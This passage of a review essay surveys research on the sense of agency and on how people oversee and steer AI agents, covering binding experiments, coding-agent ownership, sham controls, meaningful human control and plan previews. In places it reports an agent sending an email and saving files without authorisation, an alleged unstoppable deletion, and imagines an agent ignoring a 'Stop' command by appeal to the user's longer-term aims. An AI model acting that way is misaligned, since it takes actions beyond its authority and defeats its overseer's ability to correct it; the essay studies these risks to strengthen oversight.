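In a second experiment, with 23 people in the analysis, the follower's key press produced its own tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the first two gaps, but leaders and followers gave similar estimates for the gap between the follower's key press and the new tone. The leader's feeling of agency seemed to extend to the follower's action but not to its result.

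Pfister and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The last tone may have come too late, too many events may have separated it from the leader's key press, or leaders may have been too aware that the follower had caused it. The differences between leaders and followers were also small, and two of the four significant ones were only narrowly significant, in tests that looked for an effect in one direction.

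Pfister and colleagues speculate that people high in a military or company hierarchy might feel less agency over the results of their subordinates' actions. A later experiment by Caspar and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues cite, supports part of this. People felt more agency over an outcome when they acted themselves than when they told someone else to act.

### Giving an instruction to a computer

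Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first study analysed data from 35 online participants. A participant's key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the gap between key press and beep, showed no significant error in judging the gap between beep and voice, and overestimated the gap between voice and movement.

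The researchers thought this task had two weaknesses. The beep came between the person's instruction and the computer's response, and nobody had a reason to care where the square went. They therefore designed a simpler game for their second study:

1. The participant presses the left or right arrow key (a specific instruction) or the space bar (a general one).
2. After 300 to 700 milliseconds, the voice says "left" or "right". It repeats the participant's choice after an arrow key and picks at random after the space bar.
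3. After another 200 to 600 milliseconds, a ghost-shaped character moves in that direction and wins or loses 10 points.

Fifty people took part, and the analysis covered 47. The average error for the gap between the key press and the voice was −41.9 milliseconds, which indicates binding. The average error for the gap between the voice and the movement was +30.6 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants seemed to have an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response but not over the outcome, much like Pfister's leaders.

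Neither gap depended on whether the instruction was specific or general. But participants' ratings of how far they had caused the movement depended heavily on the instruction. After choosing a direction, most said they had caused the movement, but after pressing the space bar, most said they had not, whether they had won or lost points.

These judgements were right both times, because an arrow key determined where the character went and the space bar did not. Binding was the same in both cases, so it did not reflect this difference in control. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their behalf can't rely on the immediate feeling and have to get people to stop and think about what they caused.

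If the pattern carries over to AI agents, an overseer's immediate feeling of agency would attach to the agent's first visible response, such as a reply of "Understood", regardless of what the agent did next. She would have to check what the agent did to judge whether she had changed the outcome.

People tend to underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of the gap's length and analysed the remaining errors. If they fitted one regression to all the trials, as seems likely, those errors must average roughly zero overall, so a negative average for one gap almost guarantees a positive average for the other. The study gives good evidence that the errors differed between the two gaps, by about 73 milliseconds, but weaker evidence that binding was absent from the second. The uncorrected errors in the first study showed a similar pattern.

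Besides differing in their distance from the key press, the two gaps began and ended with different kinds of events. The first ran from a finger movement to a spoken word, and the second from a spoken word to a movement on the screen. People may be better at timing one than the other for reasons unrelated to agency.

When participants could choose the direction, they went for the points in 99% of trials, and the researchers dropped the few exceptions from the analysis. The study therefore also can't show whether people still say "I caused that" when a specific instruction leads to a bad result. This limit matters especially for oversight, because an overseer faces that judgement when she regrets an instruction that an agent followed exactly.

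Participants worked at home, where nobody could check their headphones or attention. The computer ran a simple script, not a language model, and every delay was under a second. An AI agent, by contrast, may take dozens of actions between an instruction and its outcome. Didion and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to personal agents or to systems whose actions have serious consequences.

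### A partner that could step in

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss found that people's sense of agency doesn't simply fall as a machine does more, though the experiments so far could suggest that it does. Participants watched a growing circle and had to stop it before it turned red, or they would lose the most points. They worked alone in some blocks, and in others a virtual partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling emoji, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a program that acted in 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

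When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded at once and the circle turned green 600 to 1,000 milliseconds later. Participants held down the space bar to reproduce that delay, then rated their control from 1 to 100. A second experiment used longer delays and added a condition in which Bobby only watched. In the table, a lower ratio means stronger binding.

| Experiment and condition | Average control rating | Reproduced gap divided by real gap |
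|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people): alone | 69 | 0.98 |
| 1: Bobby could act | 63 | 0.91 |
| 2 (102 people): alone | 72 | 0.89 |
| 2: Bobby only watched | 70 | 0.87 |
| 2: Bobby could act | 62 | 0.84 |

The analysis includes only trials in which the participant stopped the circle, so the key press was equally effective with and without Bobby. Participants still reported less control when Bobby could have acted, but their binding was stronger.

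Le and colleagues explain the two results separately. Reported control may fall because people have to consider what their partner might do, which makes it harder to decide whether to act and spreads the responsibility. Binding may rise because people could leave the circle to Bobby, which makes stopping it themselves a more deliberate decision. The tones are another possible explanation. Bobby's tone had a different pitch, so participants who heard their own knew that they, and not Bobby, had stopped the circle.

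The drop in reported control is better established than the increase in binding. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times as likely if binding differed between working alone and working with Bobby as if it did not. Combining both experiments raised this to 3. In the second experiment, binding didn't differ significantly between Bobby acting and Bobby watching, so it is unclear whether the partner has to be able to act for binding to increase. Reported control, however, clearly fell only when Bobby could act.

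Other studies have found both effects. *Temporal binding and social perception* cites several in which binding increased when people acted with someone else, or merely believed that another person was involved. Le and colleagues cite work by Ciardo and colleagues in which people reported less control when a robot could step in, but not when a mechanical pump could. The effect may depend on whether people see the other party as having intentions of its own. But participants' general tendency to attribute human qualities to machines did not predict either measure in Le and colleagues' first experiment.

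The evidence on computer partners is mixed, though. Obhi and Hall had people press a space bar jointly with a partner. According to Didion and colleagues, Obhi and Hall found binding with a human partner but not the same effect with a computer, although people still reported agency when told they had caused the result.

Anyone who claims that automation reduces the sense of agency needs to specify which measure they mean. In Berberian's cockpit, binding and ratings fell together. In Didion's game, a specific instruction raised the ratings and left binding unchanged, and in Le's task the two moved in opposite directions. A company comparing two agent interfaces could therefore find that users report more control with one and show more binding with the other.

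Le's task also resembles one part of oversight. An overseer whose agent can act at any moment may report little control even when every correction she sends works. Her report would reasonably describe her situation as a whole, but it would provide little information about the effect of any one correction.

### Ownership and control with coding and writing tools

Studies of people using language models usually examine psychological ownership, the feeling that a result is "mine", which overlaps with felt agency but isn't the same. According to *Vibe Interventions (2026)*, ownership can grow out of perceived control, close knowledge of the thing and effort put into it. The paper cites research in which having more influence over an AI-written text made people feel more strongly that it was theirs, but personalising the text to them did not do so by itself.

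In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) compared students' survey answers with records of their work. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application with coding agents, and 33 of the 36 students answered the survey. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 48% disagreed. They typically credited themselves with half of the ideas but a fifth of the code. One student said, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer."

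Students knew little about the code they had directed the agent to write. The typical student had read 30% of it before saving it to the project. More than half could not change the code without the agent, and 58% could not explain any part of it to a colleague. Yet 52% felt responsible for its defects, including six students who could not have fixed them themselves.

The researchers then looked at the commits, or saved batches of changes, in each project. Students had to label each commit with the agent that had produced it and whether anyone had edited the code by hand. For the 15 students whose own commits carried such labels, the share of the code that they claimed was unrelated to the share of their commits with any handwritten code. Eleven of them had never declared any handwritten code, but typically claimed 20% of the code. Some may have counted their ideas as part of the code, as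 one student explicitly did. The labels are also imperfect evidence of what students did, because many followed the rules only in part.

The share of a team's code that the agent had committed did not predict how much ownership the team's members felt, but students who said they had read more of the code reported more ownership. Reading may have made the code feel like theirs, or students who already felt that way may have read more carefully. Pinto and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because the study had only 33 students and made many comparisons.

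Comparing the two members of each pair controls for differences between projects. In 10 of the 14 pairs where this comparison was possible, the student with more commits felt more ownership of the code. These students did not report knowing the code significantly better than their partners. Directing the agent more often seems to have given them a stronger feeling of ownership but not the knowledge needed to correct its work.

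A programming experiment with a chat assistant also found a large drop in ownership. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)*, people who worked with ChatGPT said that 44.6% of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 80.8% for people without AI. Half of the 26 people without AI claimed sole authorship, but only two of the 29 with ChatGPT did. These are self-reports too, and the lower figure may be accurate, since ChatGPT could have written much of the code.

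People who write with AI sometimes report a strong sense of control. In *From Use to Oversight (2026)*, participants said they felt in control because the assistant's suggestions fitted what they had written and they could still write their own text. Having to enter one instruction at a time also kept them involved, though several described moments when they lost some control. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'? (2025)*, some writers felt in control because they directed the AI, and others because they kept their usual way of writing. One felt in control because they had deleted a few of the sentences. A writer can delete a sentence before anyone reads it, but someone overseeing an email agent may not see a message until the agent has sent it.

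Designers can also let people steer before the AI produces anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates (2026)* reports that both AI professionals and creative professionals rated this approach positively for agency and control. The one participant who said current tools very often reduced their agency gave some of the highest ratings. Only two participants in that comparison were creative professionals, so the paper presents its ideas about who benefits most as hypotheses.

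All of these studies rely on what people say, usually after the work is over. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that support thinking, and found a lack of objective measures. They also analysed the brain activity of 27 people who played a card game involving risk, with and without what they believed was AI help. Electrical activity differed between the conditions, and they propose using it to track felt agency continuously. This would suit long tasks, where binding is hard to use. But this activity also changes with how people process information, so the difference could mean that participants thought about the game differently when they expected help.

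Neither of the two programming studies varied how long a correction took to have an effect. In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) plan a related experiment in which people will use a writing assistant for four weeks. They will vary whether the user or the system starts the work and how far the user can steer it. Four weeks would be long enough to see whether people get used to an assistant that acts first, which the short experiments with autopilots and ghosts could not show.

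## Does feeling in control go with being in control?

Feeling in control usually goes with being in control, but either can occur without the other. A person has control if acting differently would have changed the result. Her feeling of control also depends on what she expected and whether she likes the result. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Feels in control | Feels less in control |
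|---|---|---|
| **Has control** | She decides not to tap a sensor, and a muscle stimulator stays off because it waits for her own muscle signal. | She stops a growing circle herself in a game where a virtual partner could also have stopped it. |
| **Has no control** | She presses a button at a pedestrian crossing that does nothing. | She decides not to tap, and the stimulator moves her finger anyway. |

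Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested both tapping examples in *Myo Action*. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their control at 6.1 on average when the stimulator waited for their muscle signal, and at 1.5 when it moved their finger regardless. The circle comes from the game with the virtual partner Bobby. Players felt somewhat less control when Bobby could step in, although their own key press worked just as well.

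### Controls that do nothing

Some crossing buttons and "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that people defend these buttons on the grounds that they do little harm and give a sense of control. Social media settings can work the same way, because users often can't tell whether a setting has changed anything.

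In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Users often held themselves responsible when the feed didn't match what they had asked for. An overseer whose stop message has no effect might similarly assume she worded it badly.

The effect was much smaller when Hsu and colleagues tested it again. In their experiment, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed with no slider, a working slider, or a fake one that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but actually shuffled them. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. This fits the idea that satisfaction rose because they expected the slider to work, rather than because they liked having a control on the screen.

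The best-known evidence for an "illusion of control" comes from Ellen Langer, who reported in 1975 that people were more reluctant to sell or exchange a lottery ticket if they had chosen it themselves. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested the idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received them at random, and won if the computer drew one of the three. The two groups rated their chances almost equally, at 5.49 and 5.45 on a nine-point scale. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents of a 50-cent bonus.

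Langer's participants may have kept their tickets because they liked the football player pictured on them, or because they would have regretted giving up a winner. Choosing seemed to raise people's confidence in only a few cases, which Klusowski and colleagues attribute to beliefs those people already held. Someone who thinks the middle ticket is luckier will choose it if she can, and then rate her chances higher than someone who received a ticket at random.

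A control that does nothing therefore doesn't automatically make people feel in control. They probably need some reason to think it works, and agent software can give them several. The overseer's message appears in the chat, a typing indicator may come on, and the agent may reply "Understood", all before anything has changed. She has more reason to mistakenly believe she is in control than a lottery player who knows the odds.

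### When the machine moves first

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) tested how far a machine can get ahead of a person before she stops feeling that she acted. Twelve people tapped a target on a touchscreen as fast as they could. Electrodes on the forearm could also make the ring finger tap by stimulating a muscle. The stimulation came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Participants rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

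When the stimulation coincided with the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to people's normal reaction time, the average was 6.81, but the device no longer made them faster. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings, written here so that felt agency falls as the speed-up grows:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (P − t_0)))

A is felt agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the speed-up, or how many milliseconds sooner the tap came than the person's usual reaction time. The constant t_0, 77.6 milliseconds, is the speed-up at which A is one half, and k, 0.017, sets how steeply the curve falls. The model gives an A of 0.79 with no speed-up, 0.49 at 80 milliseconds and 0.20 at 160.

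Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 milliseconds as an even compromise between speed and agency. Felt agency survived at that point, but only in part.

Twelve new people then tried this timing. They felt more agency than when the device acted as soon as the target appeared, but less than when they moved by themselves and felt only a tingle. When they relaxed and let the device tap for them at the same moment, they rated their agency just 1.1 on average. Trying to tap made the tap feel like their own action, but did not significantly change when it happened. One participant in the first experiment said of the taps rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (electrical muscle stimulation).

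The researchers deliberately gave participants nothing to choose between, so they couldn't test whether it matters if the device makes the right choice. In *Whose Touch is This?*, Tajima and colleagues (2022) gave 15 people a choice between two answers, one for each hand, while a device pushed one hand towards the right or wrong answer. When the person and the device chose the same answer, people reported more agency if it was right, even with the same timing. An overseer may likewise feel more in control of an agent's successes than of its failures, regardless of how much she contributed to either.

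Tanaka and colleagues also tested what happens when people try to keep still. Their 12 participants had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. A stimulator like the one in the earlier experiments fired in both cases, and people rarely managed to resist it. They had almost no control with either light, but they rated their feeling of control at an average of 3.5 for green and 1.5 for red. People kept some of the feeling of control when the machine happened to do what they wanted.

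The researchers' own device fires only when it detects the person's muscle starting to activate. In a simpler test without red lights, it made people about 23 milliseconds faster than they were unaided. In the test with both lights, ratings averaged 5.3 for green and 6.1 for red. The speed-up is much smaller than 80 milliseconds, but people could still do nothing, except when the device triggered falsely.

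None of these experiments involved AI agents, and tapping a finger is far simpler than correcting an agent. But by analogy, an agent that does what its overseer was about to ask for could leave her feeling in control for a long time. She wouldn't find out whether she could stop it until she wanted it to do something else. Summer Yue's email workflow, for example, had run well for weeks before she tried to stop it.

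### Does losing the feeling make people worse overseers?

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of research on agency and automation, suggests that losing the sense of agency may harm people's performance. In its proposed explanation, automation weakens people's sense of agency, which makes them less engaged in the task, so they take over more slowly or less well when something goes wrong.

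This could help explain the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which researchers have studied since at least the early 1980s. People who supervise an automated system struggle to detect its failures, understand its current state and decide what to do next. The usual explanations are falling vigilance, too much confidence in the system and a poor grasp of the situation.

There is some evidence for each step. Automation often lowers people's ratings of control, as in the simulated cockpit described earlier. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which people paid more attention to events they controlled and remembered them better. It also cites studies of brain activity in which people monitored the consequences of their actions less when they felt less agency. Drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers controlling their own speed.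 In another experiment, reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but drivers still failed to prevent a crash.

However, the driving experiments changed much more than felt agency. Cruise control also gives the driver less to do, and may leave her foot further from the brake. To isolate the effect of felt agency, researchers would have to vary it while keeping people's tasks, information and actual control the same, then measure how well those people took over. Without such experiments, the link between felt agency and poor takeovers is mostly a correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has stopped paying attention may feel less in control because she is doing less. The review calls agency only a "potential mediator" of the problem.

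In the red-light test, three of the 12 participants told Tanaka and colleagues that they lost interest when the stimulator moved their finger whatever they did, and one said, "I just stopped paying attention". This disengagement fits the proposed path, but these participants had lost actual control as well as the feeling of it, so giving up was a reasonable response.

A training experiment comes closer to testing whether the feeling of control itself matters. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, found that people reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster after training with stimulation that preserved their sense of agency, even with the device removed. But preserving agency meant changing the stimulation's timing, which could affect learning in other ways. Faster reactions also don't show that people would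 notice an AI agent's mistakes sooner.

Designers could try to keep people engaged by making them feel more in control than they are. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* says this raises obvious ethical questions. It would also be dangerous in oversight, because someone who trusts a broken stop button has no reason to look for a working one.

Felt agency may also not be closely linked to how people experience a system. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of giving a computer the same simple input: pressing a key, tapping a touchpad and tapping one's own arm. In the first experiment, with 21 people in the analysis, intentional binding measured with a Libet clock was 96 milliseconds for the arm, 54 for the key and 41 for the touchpad.

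In the second, 42 other people used each method for three minutes in a game where they shot at passing UFOs, then answered questions about their experience. They hit about 92% of targets with both the arm and the touchpad, and reported more control with the arm on all three questions about control, which agreed with the binding results. They hit 96% with the key. Binding had been stronger with the arm than with the key, but people rated the key higher on one of the three questions, and there was no significant difference on the other two.

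The difference between 92% and 96% meant about three more missed targets in three minutes. Bergström and colleagues suggest that felt agency influences ratings of control, but that even a small difference in performance can hide this influence. They measured binding and ratings in separate experiments, so they couldn't check whether people with stronger binding also reported more control. If performance has the same effect with AI agents, an overseer may report plenty of control over a competent agent just because the work is going well.

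### Delegation regret

People can also object to losing control even when the work has gone well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account. None had used it or a similar agent before. After each task, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5 and described what seemed most confusing or risky.

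| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this as a concern. Most still considered the email adequate or good. One said they had told OpenClaw to send it, but thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them.

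Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The person accepts that the agent did the work competently, but regrets that it acted without her authorisation. The researchers inferred this regret from the students' comments and ratings, and did not ask the students to rate it.

They also conclude that irreversibility mattered more than stakes. The assignment check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the simple file search. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers also classified the assignment check as irreversible. The difference was that the agent only identified the right file, so the student could check its answer before submitting anything. With the email, the agent took the final step itself, and another person would see the result.

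The email task also had the lowest success rating, which may account for some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to other people. A safer conclusion is that students wanted to approve actions that they couldn't undo and that someone else would see, and that high stakes alone didn't make them want to approve the agent's actions.

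When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Yet most testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through. A confirmation prompt could therefore relieve delegation regret without preventing many mistakes. The prompt does let people refuse a command, but they have to read the request to know when they should.

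### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control", which requires neither quick reactions nor a feeling of being in control. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, a master's thesis (Tiebosch, 2024), explains these conditions and connects them to the sense of agency.

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved, who may include its designers and policymakers as well as its operator.
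- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands the system well enough and understands their own responsibility for it.

An email agent can satisfy tracking while its overseer is asleep if it leaves invoices alone because of a rule she set last month. An agent that obeys at once can still fail tracing. Tiebosch gives the example of Mark, who has no medical training and tells a system to diagnose a patient. The system gets the diagnosis wrong, and the treatment harms the patient. This satisfies tracking because the system responded to Mark's request, but it fails tracing because he didn't understand how the system reached its answer and can't fairly bear the moral responsibility.

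People's reasons can conflict, so Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered them from "proximal" (close to the action) to "distal" (further from it). Wanting to unlock a door is more proximal than not wanting burglars in the house. The two authors give the example of a rule that lets the system act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. A system could therefore ignore its operator's command and still be under meaningful human control.

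This is useful when the overseer gives a command by mistake, but risky when she is correcting the agent. An agent might decide that her immediate command, "Stop", conflicts with her longer-term aim of having a tidy inbox, and carry on deleting. But she may have sent the command because the agent had misunderstood her aim. The runtime can avoid this problem by carrying out stop commands without input from the model.

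Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports the tracking condition, because people can keep a strong sense of agency when a system serves their intentions, even if it overrides some of their inputs. One example is the students who steered a dot with a computer's help, and the green- and red-light ratings also fit the argument. But the muscle-stimulation experiments show that people can feel agency when a machine happens to do what they want and would have done it regardless. That machine isn't responding to their reasons, so a strong feeling of agency is poor evidence that the tracking condition is met. It also doesn't show that anyone understands the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

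Under tracking, control means responsiveness to human reasons, which can increase along with a machine's autonomy. This is a reply to the objection that more autonomy for a machine must mean less control for people. Another objection is that people may have such control formally but not in practice. A company can write its users' goals into an agent's instructions, train an employee to oversee it and name her as the responsible person, but she may still have too little time to understand what the agent is doing or to stop it. A law requiring a stop button wouldn't ensure that she could use it in time.

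The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest person can protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447. Blaming the pilots can draw attention away from the automation, which suddenly handed them control of the aircraft in confusing conditions.

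Defenders of meaningful human control can answer that a moral crumple zone fails their conditions. Their tracing condition requires real understanding, so a job title isn't enough. Tiebosch argues that this condition protects people like Mark from unfair blame, and that a toddler could never have meaningful control of an advanced weapon, however well it followed the toddler's intentions. If the operator can't properly answer for an action, investigators can look for a designer or manager who understood the risk and had time to deal with it.

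This reply defends the definition, but it protects an operator only if someone checks whether the conditions were met. That is difficult because the amount of understanding needed varies with the system and the person. Control latency is easier to check. Investigators can ask whether a competent person, seeing what the overseer saw, could have noticed the problem, decided what to do and got a correction through before the harm occurred. If not, the overseer isn't to blame for failing to stop it, though she may still be responsible for starting the agent or giving it too much access. An overseer would have had less than two minutes to stop the alleged Claude Code deletion, while OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to stop the September run after acknowledging the alert.

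## Which interfaces help people steer well despite delay?

Some interfaces reduce the effects of a delay without shortening it. Remote-control engineers have developed three main kinds. Predictive displays show the operator where the machine will be when her command takes effect. Guiding constraints keep her movements in useful directions, and supervisory control lets her set goals while the machine handles the movements. Each has a rough counterpart in software for AI agents, though there is less evidence for those.

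### Predictive displays

An operator who steers a robot through a delay sees it where it used to be, while commands she has already sent are still on their way. A predictive display uses those commands to calculate where the robot will go, and draws the result over the old picture. For a robot with two driven wheels, the calculation is:

v = (v_L + v_R) / 2

ω = (v_R − v_L) / d

Here v_L and v_R are the speeds of the left and right wheels, d is the distance between them, v is the robot's forward speed and ω is how fast it turns, in radians per second. If the wheels are 0.3 metres apart and the operator's commands run the left one at 0.20 metres per second and the right one at 0.26, the robot moves forward at 0.23 metres per second and turns left at 0.2 radians per second. In 2.56 seconds it travels 59 centimetres and turns 29°, and the display draws that curve on the ground.

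Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, tested this with 24 novices and a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the shortest possible for a signal to the moon and back. Participants drove a simulated robot over moon-like ground and had five minutes to reach a target. Each of them drove once with the delayed video alone and once with each of three additions to it:

- **Network:** a timeline on which each key press moved along as a block until its effect became visible.
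- **Path:** lines on the ground showing where the robot would go if it carried out the commands perfectly.
- **Envelope:** a cone around the path, marking how far slipping wheels or rough ground could push the robot off course.

| Display | Average time | Pauses of at least 2.56 s | Mental demand (0 to 20) | Rating of control | Runs not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 199 s | 7.8 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
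| Network | 204 s | 12.1 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Path | 138 s | 3.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Envelope | 185 s | 6.7 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 2 |

With the path display, people were about 30% faster than with video alone, and significantly faster than with either of the other displays. They also found the task less demanding and relied less on move-and-wait. The envelope made the task feel less demanding than it did with video alone, but didn't significantly reduce time or pauses. The network display had no significant effect on time, pauses or how demanding the task felt.

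Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that a display helps when it shows the future position the operator is trying to control. With the network display, operators still had to work out from the timing where the robot would end up. Some participants who had only the video predicted this by imagining a "ghost car" ahead of the robot, but rough ground made their predictions less accurate. The network display may also have added little information because participants could learn the constant delay.

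Cardinaels and colleagues found that people rated their control somewhat higher with the network display than with video alone, although they drove no better. The paper reports no significance test for these ratings, but the results suggest that showing people a command's progress can make them feel more in control without helping them steer.

A predictive display fails when its prediction is wrong. In this experiment, the ground didn't change, nothing else moved, and the software had the robot's exact position, which a real system would have to estimate. Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, points out that such displays need an accurate model of both the machine and its surroundings, which limits them to simple tasks in familiar places. Cardinaels and colleagues suggest drawing a shorter path when the prediction becomes less reliable.

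### Previews and editable plans

For an AI agent, the closest counterpart to the path display is a preview of its next actions. OpenClaw's "Steering…" label is more like the network display, because it shows the overseer that her message is waiting but not what the agent will do in the meantime. A preview would show her that the agent will archive 12 more receipts before it reads her message. If the robot result carries over to agents, the preview should help her more than the label does. The label may still be worth having, since an agent's delay varies far more than the robot's did.

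Many coding agents offer a longer preview called plan mode, in which the agent lists its planned steps and waits for approval. Nothing runs while the overseer reads, so a correction to the plan can't arrive too late. However, the plan may contain mistakes, and the agent may not follow it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this arrangement with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones. The agent did six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

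Three of the six plans had flaws. In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, and the plan put both into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Yet 80% to 89% of people who could not edit this plan said they trusted it to produce the right result. The plan looked complete because it mentioned everything the user had asked for. Even among people who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got both transactions done correctly.

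The study may exaggerate how often people wrongly trusted the other flawed plans. He and colleagues counted trusting the plan for the credit card task as a mistake, but the agent got the right result 78% of the time when people left it alone.

People's edits could also make a good plan worse. On the three tasks where the agent's plan was perfect, edits lowered the average plan quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. In one of these tasks, setting an alarm, the agent succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases with its own plan and in 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

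A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. Of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 went wrong, almost always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action helped, but only 22% to 23% of the people who checked got the right trip. Among those who didn't check, 3% to 6% did.

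He et al. conclude that stepping in while the agent works brings more consistent benefits than editing its plan. The evidence is limited, because stepping in significantly affected the results only on the trip task, and overall success didn't differ significantly between the four groups. The agent also waited for approval at every step, so nobody had to keep up with it. The researchers recommend showing the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan. People could then see what an edit would change, much as drivers could see the path bend when they pressed a key.

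*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found that plan mode prompted people to say what they wanted earlier. In the study, 24 people used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work on spreadsheets, with and without plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps, which people could edit or run in part. With plan mode, people expressed 14% of their requirements after seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it.

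Most of this shift came from the agent's questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only ten made any change to the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly in its pane. Fourteen still praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, so an option to edit may make people feel more in control even if they don't use it. Most participants preferred plan mode, although they took longer with it (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8) and produced similar spreadsheets. The introduction to plan mode had demonstrated its features, which may have made it more appealing.

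*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that more advanced tools made editing plans feel easier but did not improve the final plans. Checking that a changed step still fits the others is harder than making the change, so the paper recommends letting people preview an edit's effects before applying it.

If an agent rewrites its whole plan after each comment, the overseer has to reread all of it to find out what changed. *Plover* (2026) presents a system for steering agents that operate graphical software. Based on observations of six users, it recommends letting people change a single step without rewriting the rest of the plan, and giving them a clear summary of how a new plan differs from the old one.

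*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of what appears to be the same system. One of its authors stepped in on 26 tasks that the agent had failed and improved 23 of them. This shows what an expert can do with an editable plan, and the system's authors present it as an upper bound.

### Guiding constraints

Rosenberg built guides for remote control, called virtual fixtures. They work like a ruler, which guides a pencil along a straight line so the person drawing doesn't have to watch it as closely. The operator feels the guide at her own end of the connection, so it pushes back immediately even when the picture arrives late.

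Six people controlled a robot arm by moving their own arm inside an exoskeleton, and put pegs into holes as fast as they could. Acrylic sheets in front of them, which they could feel but not see, guided their movements. In the best arrangement, one sheet kept the hand level with the holes, another led it across to the target, and two more funnelled the peg into the hole.

| Delay | Average time without guidance | Average time with the best guidance |
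|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 s | 1.04 s |
| 250 ms | 1.73 s | 1.08 s |
| 450 ms | 1.84 s | 1.06 s |

Without guidance, the delays made movements take 36% and 44% longer. People stopped in front of the hole and waited for the picture to catch up. With the best guidance, the increases were 4% and 2%, and neither was statistically significant. A test with six people could miss a small effect, but the guidance clearly removed most of the slowdown. People were faster with guidance and a 450-millisecond delay than with no guidance and no delay.

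Rosenberg also tried a sheet on which people rested their unused hand. It helped them sense where the board was but didn't guide the peg, and the delays still added 25% and 43%. This suggests that the other sheets helped mainly by guiding people's movements.

Rosenberg argues that virtual fixtures suit unfamiliar places because they don't require a detailed model of the surroundings. But the best arrangement led the hand to one hole, so someone had to know where that hole was. If the target moves, the guide will take the operator to the wrong place.

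### Standing limits for agents

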